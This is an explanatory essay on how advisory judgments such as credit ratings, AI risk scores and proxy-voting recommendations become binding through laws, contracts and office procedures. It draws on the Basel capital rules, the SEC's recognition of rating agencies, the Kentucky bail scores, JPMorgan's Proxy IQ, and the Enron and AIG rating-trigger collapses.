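# How advisory AI judgments become binding when rules, contracts and procedures cite them

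## Ratings, scores and the line between advice and decision

A credit rating is a private agency's letter grade for how likely a borrower or a security is to pay its debts. Formally it is an opinion, and investors are free to disregard it. Many scores and recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems are also formally advice, and the judge, doctor or welfare official who receives them keeps the power to decide. Either can still settle an outcome once a law, a contract or an office procedure attaches consequences to it.

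Suppose an agency lowers its rating of a bank from A− to BBB+. A fund manager who holds the bank's bonds may read the agency's reasons, find them weak and keep the bonds. A second bank, which has lent the first one $100 million for five years, may have to hold more capital (funds that can absorb losses) against the loan even if it agrees with the fund manager. The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, publishes risk weights for such loans. In countries that allow ratings in regulation, its *Standardised approach* counts a loan at 30% of its amount if the borrowing bank is rated between A+ and A−, and at 50% if it is rated between BBB+ and BBB−. If the supervisor requires capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount, the downgrade raises the requirement on this loan from $2.4 million to $4 million.

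The lending bank's analysts may agree with the fund manager that the agency got the rating wrong, but the bank still can't use a lower risk weight than the rating sets. The standard requires the bank to do its own analysis and to use a higher weight if it finds more risk than the rating implies.

The effect of a downgrade also depends on how the table divides the scale. A fall from A+ to A− leaves the lender's requirement unchanged, but a fall of one more notch raises it by two thirds. A large, sudden consequence of a small change that crosses a threshold is called a cliff effect. On a loan of three months or less, however, the lender may use a weight of 20% on both sides of that threshold, so the same opinion from the agency leaves the requirement unchanged.

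### How agencies make ratings, and who pays

At S&P Global Ratings, one of the largest agencies, the process begins when a borrower asks for a rating, according to the agency's *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024). Analysts make a first evaluation, meet the borrower's managers and study its finances, its industry and the countries it works in. A committee reviews their recommendation and votes. The agency then notifies the borrower, publishes the grade and keeps watching for reasons to change it. A few agencies instead rely almost entirely on a mathematical model of financial data.

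A credit rating ranks bonds by how likely they are to default. An AA bond is, in the agency's opinion, less likely to default than a BBB bond, but neither grade stands for an exact probability. S&P Global Ratings distinguishes its opinions from those of doctors and lawyers because, it says, a rating is meant as information and contains no prognosis or recommendation. *The ABCs of Credit Ratings*, published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, similarly tells the public that a rating is not advice to buy, sell or hold, does not consider a bond's price and covers only credit risk.

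Since the 1970s the large rating agencies have mainly charged the issuer, the borrower whose bonds they grade. This creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants to keep a client has a reason to grade it generously. S&P Global Ratings keeps its commercial staff out of the rating committees for this reason. Issuers' fees also let the agency publish its grades to everyone free of charge. Some agencies charge subscribers instead. Fewer people then see the ratings, and the pressure comes from investors, who may want a high grade or a low one depending on what they hold.

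Investment grade covers ratings of BBB− and above at S&P, and Baa3 and above at Moody's. Lower ratings are speculative grade. The term began with users of ratings and once meant bonds that bank regulators and market participants thought suitable for financial institutions. S&P still describes BBB− in its table as "considered lowest investment-grade by market participants". Many rules and contracts set their cut-off between BBB− and BB+, which are one notch apart.

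US regulation has given weight only to ratings from recognised agencies, formally called Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs). The SEC began to designate such agencies in 1975, and financial firms could then satisfy certain rules by holding assets that these agencies rated highly (Soroushian, *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*, 2016). US regulators rewrote most of those rules after the crisis of 2007–09, so the Basel example does not describe an American bank today. Agencies can still be recognised, and the SEC (2025) counted ten that were at the end of 2024.

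When a credit rating agency applies to register, the SEC checks whether it has the money, managers and controls to follow its own stated methods. The SEC does not judge the quality of the ratings, because the law forbids it to regulate their substance or the methods behind them. Its staff write that registration is not a "seal of approval". A rule that cites a recognised agency's rating therefore gives legal effect to an opinion whose content the SEC has no power to correct.

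### How an AI score reaches the person who decides

Officials usually see an AI system's output in the file or on the screen they already use. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement at a selective US university. A model trained on past admissions uses an applicant's academic record and other recorded characteristics to compute a probability of admission. The system converts the probability into a score from 1 to 10 and shows it to the admissions officer beside the essays and recommendation letters. Officers may use the score to choose which files to read early, or to give a second look to one they might have passed over, but no score leads to automatic admission or rejection.

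Other systems do more than show a score. In a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues summarise, child-welfare hotline workers saw a risk score and needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool's recommendation. A Kentucky bail reform that Albright studied turned a risk score into a recommended default for the judge. A doctor may see the output as an alert in a patient's electronic record. A recruiter may open a list of applicants that software has already sorted, and if they stop reading halfway down, they have followed the software's advice on everyone below, perhaps without noticing.

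### Incorporation, and what it means to be bound

An advisory output is a score, rating, classification or recommendation that someone else is formally free to disregard. Incorporation means writing such an output into a law, contract or procedure so that consequences follow from it. An output is binding in practice when changing it would usually change the decision, whatever its formal status.

The Basel table makes an agency's ratings binding by incorporating them into law. This affects every bank under the rule, including banks that would never have chosen to consult the agency.

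Two parties can make a rating binding on themselves by contract. A pension fund may instruct its manager to hold nothing rated below A−. Under that instruction, the manager in the opening example would have to sell, even though no regulation applied. A loan agreement may contain a rating trigger, a clause that imposes a duty, such as posting collateral, when a rating falls below a stated level.

Procedure is the least visible way for advice to become binding, because it can be set by an internal instruction that nobody outside the office ever reads. The head of an office tells staff to give written reasons for every override, meaning a human decision that departs from the advisory output, or to get a supervisor's signature first. Officials are still formally free to disagree, but doing so now takes more time and may lose them some goodwill.

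Incorporation and binding in practice often go together, but each can occur alone. The Basel table incorporates the rating of a bank that borrows for three months, but a move from A− to BBB+ makes no difference there. Conversely, an official with ninety files to clear by evening may copy the score into the decision box although no instruction requires it. This is mechanistic reliance, which means acting on an output automatically, without making one's own assessment. The political scientist Andreas Kruck draws a related distinction for rating agencies in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (2017). In his account, regulators put an agency "in authority" when they delegate a task to it, while investors may treat it as "an authority" because of its expertise. Official endorsement strengthens an agency's standing as "an authority" but is not the only source of that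 standing, so investors may still defer to a rating after regulators delete it from a rule.

### Testing whether advice binds

The obvious measure of deference to a tool is the override rate, the share of cases in which the human decision differs from the tool's output. A very low rate alone cannot show whether reviewers are deferring to the tool or agreeing with it, since reviewers and tools often work from the same evidence and many cases are easy.

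A better test is to change the tool's output while keeping the case the same, and check whether the decision changes. In an invented example, two benefits offices, North and South, each decide the same 1,000 applications with the help of a tool that recommends granting or refusing. Both override the tool in 50 cases, a rate of 5%. Officials in North read the file and decide before they open the recommendation, while officials in South open the recommendation first and check the file only for obvious mistakes. Testing the offices would mean giving the same files, with every recommendation reversed, to colleagues who have the same habits and have not seen the files.

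| Invented figures, 1,000 cases | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the original recommendation | 950 | 950 |
| Decisions that change when the recommendation is reversed | 30 | 900 |
| Decisions that match the reversed recommendation | 80 | 950 |

Reversing the tool's recommendations changes only 30 decisions in North, all in close cases. The 50 cases in which officials had departed from the tool now count as agreement, because the reversed recommendations match the officials' own judgment, but the override rate still rises from 5% to 92%. In South, 900 decisions change and the override rate stays at 5%, because officials there usually follow the tool whichever way it recommends. The advice is therefore binding in practice in South but not in North, although an auditor with only the original records would have found the two offices identical.

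Taking the tool away altogether may not show how much it mattered. South's officials might then read the files properly and reach nearly the same results as before, which would make it look as if the tool had never had any influence. Trials that supply a score in some cases and withhold it in others have the same problem. Imai and colleagues, in a trial that Lee and colleagues also summarise, found that giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. That result alone could mean that the judges ignored the assessment or that it merely confirmed what they already thought.

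Reversing real recommendations would mean giving officials bad advice about real people. Lee and colleagues avoided this by using two models of similar accuracy, since such models often disagree about the same person. They could choose at random which model's score an admissions officer saw without giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse. Across 19,545 applications, showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission on average. The score therefore seems to have been advisory in practice as well as in form, at least for disagreements of the size that two sound models produce.

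With a written rule, the test may need no experiment, since anyone can replace A− with BBB+ in the Basel table and read off the new weight. Where habit or procedure makes the output binding, someone has to observe how people decide. It is also worth changing the output in both directions, because other rules probably treat the two directions differently, as the Basel rule does. For example, if an office requires a supervisor's signature for leniency but not for severity, its staff may be free to override a recommendation to grant but not a recommendation to refuse.

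### Where the comparison needs care

S&P, Moody's and Fitch together accounted for 94% of the credit ratings outstanding at recognised agencies at the end of 2023, according to the SEC, though only 59% of those for insurance companies. Every recognised agency must publish its rating history and yearly statistics on how often the borrowers in each grade defaulted or moved to another grade, so outsiders can compare old grades with what happened next. However, the SEC warns that no agreed method exists for measuring the accuracy of ratings, and agencies define their grades differently. The public record is also becoming less complete, because agencies now issue many private ratings, which they show only to the issuer or to chosen investors. Insurers commonly use private ratings as well as public ones to work out their capital requirements.

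AI outputs, by contrast, can be cheap to produce, private and specific to each case. The two admissions models used the same features and design and differed only slightly in their historical data, yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale. An admissions office could replace one model with the other without any applicant finding out. When a rating agency publicly downgrades a bank, it tells the bank, and any investor can look up the rating and dispute it. Only a few staff see an applicant's score, and admissions has no equivalent of a default that would later show the score was wrong.

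## How a law that cites a judgment gives it force

US law has attached consequences to credit ratings since the early 1930s, about twenty years after John Moody published his first grades for railroad bonds. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Frank Partnoy, 1999) traces the practice to bank examiners. In 1930 the Federal Reserve Banks began to consult ratings when they inspected the bonds that their member banks owned. Gustav Osterhus, an official in New York, devised a formula that reduced a portfolio's ratings to a single number for its "desirability". In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, put ratings into a formal rule. A bank could record a bond rated BBB or higher at the price it had paid, but had to write off part of the value of a lower-rated bond, whatever its own managers thought of the borrower.

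In February 1936 the Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, went further and forbade banks to buy bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". A note to the ruling referred banks to recognised rating manuals for the meaning of these terms. A doubtful bond needed the support of at least two manuals. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed the test. Bankers protested, and the Missouri Bankers Association called it unprecedented to let private agencies judge what makes a sound investment. In May O'Connor told bankers in California that each bank's directors were still responsible for its investments, and that his office did not intend to delegate that responsibility to the rating services.

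However, Gilbert Harold, who published a book on bond ratings in 1938, wrote that bond dealers could almost never sell a bank anything rated below BBB. O'Connor may well have meant what he said in California, but a director who bought a BB bond had to defend the purchase against a ruling that referred to the rating manuals. Companies responded too, because they now had a reason to get a grade before issuing a bond. Until then, agencies had graded bonds after they were issued.

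Little changed between 1940 and the credit crises of the early 1970s. When brokers calculate their capital, they must deduct a percentage of the market value of their securities, called a haircut. In 1975 the SEC set smaller haircuts for bonds that recognised agencies rated investment grade, because it considered such bonds usually easier to sell and steadier in price. The 1936 ruling had accepted any recognised manual, but the new rule counted only agencies that SEC staff had approved. The main criterion was that an agency already have a national reputation for reliable ratings, which was hard to earn while its ratings had no legal effect. In *Regulating the Rating Agencies*, the law professor Claire Hill (2005) counts only eight agencies approved between 1975 and early 2003. By then, mergers had reduced them to four.

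Other lawmakers used the SEC's list to confer benefits or impose requirements, as the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007) describes. For example, a company whose bonds had an investment-grade rating could register them on a shorter form, while a money market fund, which holds short-term debt for investors who want something close to cash, could buy only highly rated debt. By 2004, according to Kruck, at least eight federal statutes, some fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and rules referred to credit ratings.

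### Why regulators borrowed the grades

Regulators mostly lacked the staff and skill to grade borrowers themselves. They could have avoided grading by setting the same capital requirement for loans to all borrowers of the same type, as the first Basel accord largely did. But that gave banks a reason to choose the riskier borrowers of each type, who paid more interest for the same capital. To tell borrowers apart, a supervisor needed grades for thousands of companies, revised as conditions changed. Rating agencies already published such grades, and the issuers paid for them. As late as 2011, after Congress had told federal agencies to stop using ratings in their rules, the Federal Reserve wrote that supervisors generally lacked the resources to rate individual assets across hundreds of institutions.

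Citing a rating also lets a rule adjust without anyone amending it. When an agency downgrades a company, the capital requirement on that company's bonds can rise the same day, with no proposal, consultation or vote. The regulator has in effect agreed to opinions the agency has not yet formed. A rule that listed safe companies by name would need constant revision, and each revision would give the companies a chance to object.

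Politics also influenced how much regulators delegated to rating agencies. While the Basel Committee was negotiating its second accord, Basel II, large international banks lobbied to use their own risk models instead of agency ratings. European business groups feared that ratings-based rules would make loans more expensive for small and medium-sized firms. Kruck explains that the final accord, in 2004, therefore let banks either apply to use their internal ratings or follow a standardised approach that relied on the agencies.

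### What a grade was worth under Basel II

The standardised approach sorted corporate bonds into four bands by rating and gave each band a risk weight. A $100 million bond rated AA had a weight of 20%, so the bank needed capital equal to 8% of $20 million, or $1.6 million.

| Rating of a $100 million corporate bond | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A | 50% | $4 million |
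| BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| BB | 100% | $8 million |
| B | 150% | $12 million |
| No rating | 100% | $8 million |

When a bond's rating fell from A− to BBB+, the capital a bank had to hold against it doubled, which is a cliff effect. A fall from BBB− to BB+ took the bond out of investment grade but did not change the requirement, because both grades were in the same band. A company that expected a B had a reason not to ask for a rating, since banks needed less capital for an unrated bond than for one rated B.

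These differences affect what a borrower pays. Suppose each dollar of capital costs a bank 5 cents a year more than a dollar of borrowed money. The bank then saves $200,000 a year, or 0.2% of the amount lent, by holding the A bond instead of the BBB bond. Even if its analysts think the two companies are equally safe, it will accept an interest rate up to 0.2 percentage points lower from the A-rated company. That part of the discount comes from the table, so the company would get it even if the agency's analysis were worthless.

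### Licence or information

Partnoy calls this kind of value a regulatory licence. *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy* (Partnoy, 2009), given at an SEC roundtable after the financial crisis, compares it to a driver's licence, a permit to take part in a regulated activity. He had proposed the idea to challenge the reputational capital view, then the standard theory among legal scholars. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) likens that view to the way people use restaurant or film reviews. On that view, issuers pay an agency because investors trust its record. If it sold high grades to weak borrowers, investors would stop trusting it and issuers would have no reason to pay.

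Partnoy accepts the standard theory for a world without ratings-based rules. Once a rule cites ratings, he argues, a rating agency sells relief from the rule as well as information, and customers need the relief even if they doubt the information. He imagines a company that certifies meat and at first depends on shoppers' trust. The government then lets shoppers buy only meat with a Grade A seal from an approved certifier. Keeping the government's approval now matters more to the company than keeping shoppers' trust, and it can charge more if few rivals are approved.

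If this is right, ratings should become more important as more rules cite them, even if the agencies have not improved. Partnoy finds that pattern in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, with little change in between. The timing fits, but both periods also followed waves of defaults, which gave investors their own reasons to want a second opinion on borrowers. Hill dates the later surge in demand for ratings to the failure of the railway company Penn Central and other large defaults.

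A change to the rules for money market funds shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In 1991 the SEC limited each fund's holdings of second-tier commercial paper (short-term company debt with less than the top rating) to 5% of its assets. Partnoy cites a Federal Reserve working paper in which Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post found that these holdings fell from 8.2% of the funds' assets ($24.7 billion) in the second half of 1989 to 0.01% ($23 million) in December 1991. The extra yield that second-tier borrowers paid over first-tier ones rose from 0.21 percentage points in June 1990 to 0.47 in February 1991.

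However, the share had already fallen to 4.2% in the first half of 1990, before the SEC proposed the limit in July. Several issuers of well-rated paper had defaulted, so some funds were probably cutting their holdings anyway. The rule also let funds keep 5%, but they kept almost nothing, perhaps partly because they worried about bad publicity. The rule very likely mattered, as Crabbe and Post concluded, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall it caused.

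Hill thinks Partnoy overstates his case. She grants that favourable regulatory treatment is an important part of a rating's value, but points to purchases that it does not explain. A company that only wanted to satisfy a rule would have bought the cheapest rating that did so. Most rules required one rating, yet companies routinely bought two, from Moody's and S&P, although Fitch was also recognised and probably charged less. Investors also accepted lower returns on a bond when Moody's and S&P gave it the same rating than when the ratings came from Fitch and one of the other two.

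Regulation may have helped create the habit of buying two ratings. The 1936 ruling called for two manuals in doubtful cases, and the SEC's capital rule for brokers required two ratings for some securities. But neither rule explains why issuers preferred the two most expensive agencies, so this part of the defence is still convincing.

Her other main argument is that companies also pay for ratings they expect to be below investment grade, where she says the rules offer no benefit. This argument is weaker, because some rules did distinguish between the lower grades. According to Partnoy, the capital charge for insurers in the late 1990s was 2% of a bond's value if it was rated BB, 4.5% if B and 10% if CCC. A company that rose from B to BB therefore became cheaper for insurers to lend to, even though its bonds were still below investment grade.

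Default records support Hill up to a point, because S&P's grades put borrowers in the right order. Over fifteen years, 0.52% of the securities it rated AAA defaulted, against 19.52% of those rated BB and 54.38% of those rated CCC. Partnoy replies that investors could have learned at least as much from credit spreads, the extra interest that the market demands from riskier borrowers. Hill admits that this is hard to disprove, partly because a high rating lowers a company's borrowing costs, which helps it avoid default.

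### The recognition of DBRS

Researchers can separate the effect of a rating's legal status from the effect of its information when the status changes but the content stays the same. This happened in February 2003, when the SEC recognised the Canadian agency Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, Kisgen and Strahan (2010) studied companies rated by both DBRS and agencies that the SEC already recognised. After the decision, bond yields moved in the direction implied by the DBRS grade. A company's cost of borrowing fell by 39 basis points (0.39 percentage points) for each notch by which DBRS rated it above the other agencies, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

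The study is persuasive because the effect came mainly from companies that DBRS rated higher than the other agencies did. Under a rule that requires an investment-grade rating from at least one recognised agency, a higher rating from DBRS can let in buyers who were previously barred, while a lower one has no effect because the older ratings still satisfy the rule. If investors had only learned from the SEC's decision that DBRS was good at its job, they should also have marked down the companies it rated lower. Soroushian adds that values rose where the DBRS ratings reduced regulatory requirements.

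The study cannot fully separate the force of law from the force of private rules that copy it. Many investors' own guidelines called for ratings from recognised agencies, so some of the new buyers may have been following a contract rather than a regulation. The 39 basis points also measure only what recognition added, not how much the same grades were worth to investors before February 2003, when they carried no legal benefit in the United States. The result therefore shows that regulation adds something to a rating's value, but it is consistent with Hill's claim that investors also pay attention to the information in ratings.

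### When the law only rewards following advice

A court can give ratings weight even where no regulation cites them. In *Glennie v. Abitibi-Price*, a 1996 case that Hill quotes, a federal court in Michigan considered whether the managers of a retirement plan had been prudent in buying an investment contract from an insurer that later got into trouble. The court said that ratings do not settle whether a purchase is prudent, but that a manager who bought such a contract from an insurer rated below investment grade would almost certainly breach the duty owed to the plan's members. After such a ruling, managers can still disagree with the agencies, but they know that a decision in line with the ratings will be easier to defend.

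Proxy advisers owe some of their influence to a similar reward. These firms, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, recommend how investors should vote at companies' annual meetings on matters such as directors and executive pay. In 2003 the SEC required investment managers who vote their clients' shares to adopt written procedures for voting in the clients' best interests. The procedures had to address conflicts of interest, such as a manager's wish to win business from the company whose directors are up for election. The SEC accepted that a manager could handle such conflicts by following a policy set in advance and based on an independent third party's recommendations.

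Two letters from SEC staff in 2004, which the staff withdrew in 2018, made it even easier to rely on a proxy adviser. A manager could review the adviser's general procedures for handling conflicts instead of investigating its conflicts company by company. Neither the rule nor the letters required anyone to vote as ISS recommended. But following the recommendation gave a manager a ready answer if a client complained of a conflict, while a manager who departed from it had to explain why.

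Apart from the law, managers had a practical reason to rely on advisers, since a manager with shares in thousands of companies cannot study every ballot. Sadowsky (2026), in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, attributes the advisers' rise to agreement with them being "efficient, defensible, and auditable". She writes as a company director, a group the advisers often criticise, but her explanation fits the rule. As with override rates, a high rate of agreement between advisers and investors proves little by itself, though some managers may have set their systems to copy the recommendation unless somebody intervenes.

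In January 2026 JPMorgan Chase's asset-management arm decided to stop using proxy advisers in the United States, which the bank called an industry first in a memo seen by Reuters (*JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, 2026). It replaced them with an internal AI system called Proxy IQ. According to Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, the system analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis*, writes instead that the bank will rely on AI tools to research companies and "make voting decisions". The second description would make Proxy IQ's output the vote itself rather than advice. Which description is more accurate depends on what portfolio managers do when they disagree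 with the system.

The legal benefit of using an outside adviser does not transfer easily to such a system. The adviser's recommendation was useful because it came from someone without the manager's conflicts. JPMorgan lends to and advises many of the companies in which its funds own shares, and using its own software doesn't remove that conflict. A fixed policy that software applies to every company could still help show that nobody changed a particular vote to please a client, but the bank would then have to answer for the system's design. Sadowsky argues that AI moves the judgment into the choice of model, training data, weightings and override rules, where companies have more trouble seeing it.

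The change also narrows the reach of any single recommendation. ISS and Glass Lewis sell their advice to many investors, so one recommendation can influence how many of them vote. Proxy IQ serves a single firm, although Paul, Weiss put that firm's assets at about $4 trillion. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Proxy Advisory Practices*, the law professor Masaki Iwasaki writes that outside advisers also use AI, mainly to extract, classify and score information, and that it may come to shape the recommendations themselves.

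The SEC has also tried to regulate the advisers directly. In 2020 it classed their advice as "solicitation", the legal term for asking shareholders for their votes, so advisers had to disclose conflicts and give companies a chance to respond. It later withdrew part of that rule, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the classification. Fenwick's *AI is Coming for Proxy Advisory Firms* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to increase their oversight of proxy advisers and investigate possible breaches of antitrust and other laws. At the start of 2026 the 2003 rule still required managers who voted for clients to vote in the clients' best interests, but it did not require them to follow an adviser or an AI system. The managers could no longer rely on the 2004 letters.

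### A statute that cites a risk score

Kentucky did something similar with an algorithm in 2011, when its legislature told judges to consider a risk score in deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The bail reform that Albright studied turned the score into a recommended default. Judges may depart from that default, whereas a bank under Basel II could not go below the weight that a rating set.

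A default can still influence a judge who learns nothing from the score. Suppose a judge releases a defendant who then commits a robbery. If the score was low and the statute favoured release, the judge can cite both in defence. If the judge released the defendant against the recommendation, the decision looks like a personal mistake. Hill describes the same incentive among chief executives, who buy the customary second rating partly to avoid blame if the bond sells badly without it. For judges, a recommendation to release probably offers more protection than one to detain, because the public hears about crimes by people a judge released but can't observe how a detained person would have behaved.

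This sort of protection is weaker than a capital requirement and may not last. Bank supervisors can recalculate a bank's capital and order it to raise more. A judge who returns to old habits and repeatedly departs from the default may face no comparable check if the statute allows each departure. How strongly such a law binds judges depends on whether they have to give reasons, whether anyone reads those reasons, and what happens to a judge whose reasons are weak.

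Partnoy's idea of a regulatory licence applies only partly here. A statute that cites a particular tool could make that tool valuable to its supplier, much as the SEC's list made ratings valuable to the agencies. But a defendant does not choose the tool and can't buy a second score, whereas a company that dislikes its rating can pay another recognised agency for a better one. Under many of the old rules, one good rating was enough.

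## How contracts and investment mandates make a judgment binding

Investors and lenders also write credit ratings into agreements when no regulation requires it. A client who hires a bond manager wants a limit on risk, because a manager who earns more from high returns may take chances with the client's money. An instruction to buy nothing too risky would be hard to enforce, because once a bond had lost value, each side could find an expert to defend its own view of how risky it had been. An instruction to buy nothing that S&P rates below BBB− leaves much less to argue about, because the client, the manager and, if necessary, a judge can all look up the grade for free.

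Neither side can easily change the grade. If the limit were on estimated losses, the manager could choose a model that gives low estimates, and even the market price of a bond that seldom trades is partly a matter of opinion. The protection is weaker in a loan agreement that depends on the borrower's own rating, because the borrower pays the agency and may be able to switch agencies unless the contract names the agency.

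Parties who rely on a rating in this way also accept its mistakes. Unlike a bank applying the Basel table, they can waive the clause, but only if the party it protects consents. In a fund with thousands of investors, there may be nobody who can give that consent quickly.

### How a rating trigger drains a company's cash

In an invented example, a company called Harbour has sold contracts that pay out if house prices fall. Prices have fallen, and Harbour stands to lose $3 billion, though it doesn't have to pay until the contracts end. The buyers want collateral in the meantime, and a rating trigger in the contracts ties the amount to Harbour's credit rating. At AA− or higher, Harbour has to post collateral only for the part of the loss above $2 billion. Between A+ and A−, it has to cover everything above $1 billion, and below A− it has to cover the whole loss.

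| Harbour's rating | Loss on the contracts | Collateral required | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA− | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| A+ | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| BBB+ | $3 billion | $3 billion | $0.5 billion |

The first downgrade, to A+, might have a minor cause, such as doubts about Harbour's management. The buyers then demand another $1 billion of collateral, which Harbour pays in cash. Harbour now has less money for its other debts, so it is a riskier borrower, and the agency has a good reason to cut the rating again. After the second downgrade, Harbour has $0.5 billion left. If $1 billion of ordinary debt falls due the following week and nobody will lend to it, Harbour defaults, even though its loss on the contracts has stayed at $3 billion. The buyers would return the collateral if house prices recovered, but Harbour would already be bankrupt.

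Each buyer has a sensible reason to want the clause. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, point out that a loss without collateral is in effect a loan from the buyer to the seller. A buyer may be willing to lend to an AA company without security, but not to a BBB one. Similar clauses cause trouble when many buyers have them, because their demands then arrive on the same day. A buyer that waived its rights would mostly leave more cash for the others.

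### Enron

The energy trader Enron had triggers like these in its debt agreements. Pellecchia (2002), testifying for the rating agency Fitch, told the US Senate that Enron reported a loss of $618 million for the third quarter of 2001 and reduced its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Fitch warned on 25 October that a continuing loss of confidence would hurt Enron's access to capital, and on 5 November it cut the company's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating.

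Later that month Enron disclosed that a downgrade on 12 November could force it to repay $690 million within days. A further cut could make another $3.9 billion due, and Enron wrote that it would then no longer be a "going concern", according to Fox News' *Enron Hits Decade Low After Debt Warning*. S&P's rating was also at BBB−, so a cut of one more notch would be enough. Moody's and S&P both cut Enron to speculative grade on 28 November, and the company was bankrupt four days later. De Rouffignac (2001) put the debts triggered by the downgrades at $3.3 billion, somewhat less than Enron had warned, in *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk*.

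The triggers probably affected when Enron failed more than whether it failed. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rating the Raters* recounts that Enron had already admitted overstating its earnings by more than half a billion dollars, and that its shares were trading at just over a dollar on the day of the downgrade. Investors had lost confidence well before the agencies acted. Still, Moody's told the Senate committee that it was now looking more comprehensively at triggers, so the danger was known when a much larger company faced it six years later.

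### AIG

American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance organisation, with more than $1 trillion in assets. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps. Like an insurer, the seller of a swap compensates the buyer if a borrower defaults on a loan or bond. AIG guaranteed the subsidiary's promises, and S&P had rated AIG AAA since 1983. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the government's financial rescues, this rating let the subsidiary borrow cheaply and gave it more say over when it had to post collateral.

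By the end of 2007, AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt. AIG's annual report, which Soroushian quotes, described the swaps on $379 billion of that debt as providing "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". The buyers were mainly European banks. In the Panel's example, a bank with $1 billion of loans must hold $80 million of capital. It divides the loans into a junior part of $80 million, which takes the first losses, and a senior part of $920 million. It then buys a swap on the senior part from AIG's French bank. Under the first Basel accord, a claim on a bank generally counted at 20% of its amount, so the capital required for the senior part could fall from $73.6 million to about $14.7 million. The bank could pay AIG out of the savings and lend more.

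In the Panel's account, these banks' capital requirement was lower because the French subsidiary was legally a bank. AIG's rating helped by making its promise believable and its collateral terms easy. Soroushian's claim that AIG in effect sold its credit rating to the banks therefore needs some qualification.

Those swaps caused few losses. By the time of the rescue, AIG had posted less than $500 million of collateral on them. The damage came from a smaller group, about $78 billion of swaps on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of other debts. Many of the debts behind these CDOs were subprime mortgages. The Panel traces AIG's losses to 125 of the subsidiary's roughly 44,000 contracts.

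The collateral that AIG owed on these swaps depended on the market value of the CDOs, the CDOs' ratings and AIG's own rating. McDonald and Paulson describe some of the terms in December 2007. Goldman Sachs had swaps on $17.1 billion of CDOs and could demand collateral once their value had fallen by more than 4%, as long as AIG's subsidiary stayed in the AA category. Société Générale had swaps on $18.6 billion, with a threshold of 8% that shrank if the ratings of AIG or the CDOs fell. The Royal Bank of Scotland had no threshold, so AIG had to cover any fall in value.

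S&P took away AIG's AAA rating in March 2005 and lowered the rating again that June. AIG nevertheless sold more than half of its CDO swaps after these downgrades. Its former chief executive, Hank Greenberg, later argued that AIG should have left the swap business when it lost the AAA rating, because buyers could then demand more collateral. The Panel found no evidence that he pressed for this at the time.

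The first demands for collateral came in the summer of 2007. AIG disputed them, because the CDOs hardly traded and each side's model gave a different value. It usually negotiated a compromise. A downgrade left much less room for negotiation, since everyone could see that it had happened.

AIG had also estimated that a one-notch downgrade by either Moody's or S&P could require $10.5 billion of extra collateral, and that downgrades by both could require $13.3 billion, according to *AIG secures £20 billion bridge loan, but still downgraded*, a Risk.net report. The figure was more than $14 billion for downgrades as deep as those that followed, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008).

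On Monday 15 September 2008, a few hours after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three large agencies downgraded AIG. S&P cut it by three notches, to A−. McDonald and Paulson give the collateral that buyers of the CDO swaps had demanded by each date:

| 2008 | Demanded | Posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
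| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

The demands rose by $8.6 billion between the Friday and the Monday, with $5.5 billion of the increase coming from Société Générale. Removing its 8% threshold entirely would account for only about $1.5 billion of that $5.5 billion, so the rest must come from other terms in its contracts or from lower values for the CDOs.

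AIG's case shows the same feedback loop as the invented example. According to ProPublica's timeline, S&P cited AIG's reduced flexibility in meeting collateral demands and its growing mortgage losses as its reasons for the downgrade. Earlier downgrades had partly caused the reduced flexibility, and the new one limited it further.

However, rating triggers were only part of AIG's problem. Buyers had demanded $23.4 billion before the last downgrade, mostly because the CDOs had lost value. AIG had also lent out its life insurance companies' securities and put much of the cash it received into mortgage investments. The borrowers could return the securities at short notice and ask for their cash back without any rating trigger, and between 12 and 30 September they asked for $24 billion. AIG lost about $21 billion on securities lending and more than $30 billion on the CDO swaps. Its executives had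 maintained that the mortgage investments would pay in full if everyone waited, but McDonald and Paulson found that some were later written down permanently. AIG was short of both cash and capital, and the triggers suddenly worsened the cash shortage on a day when almost nobody would lend.

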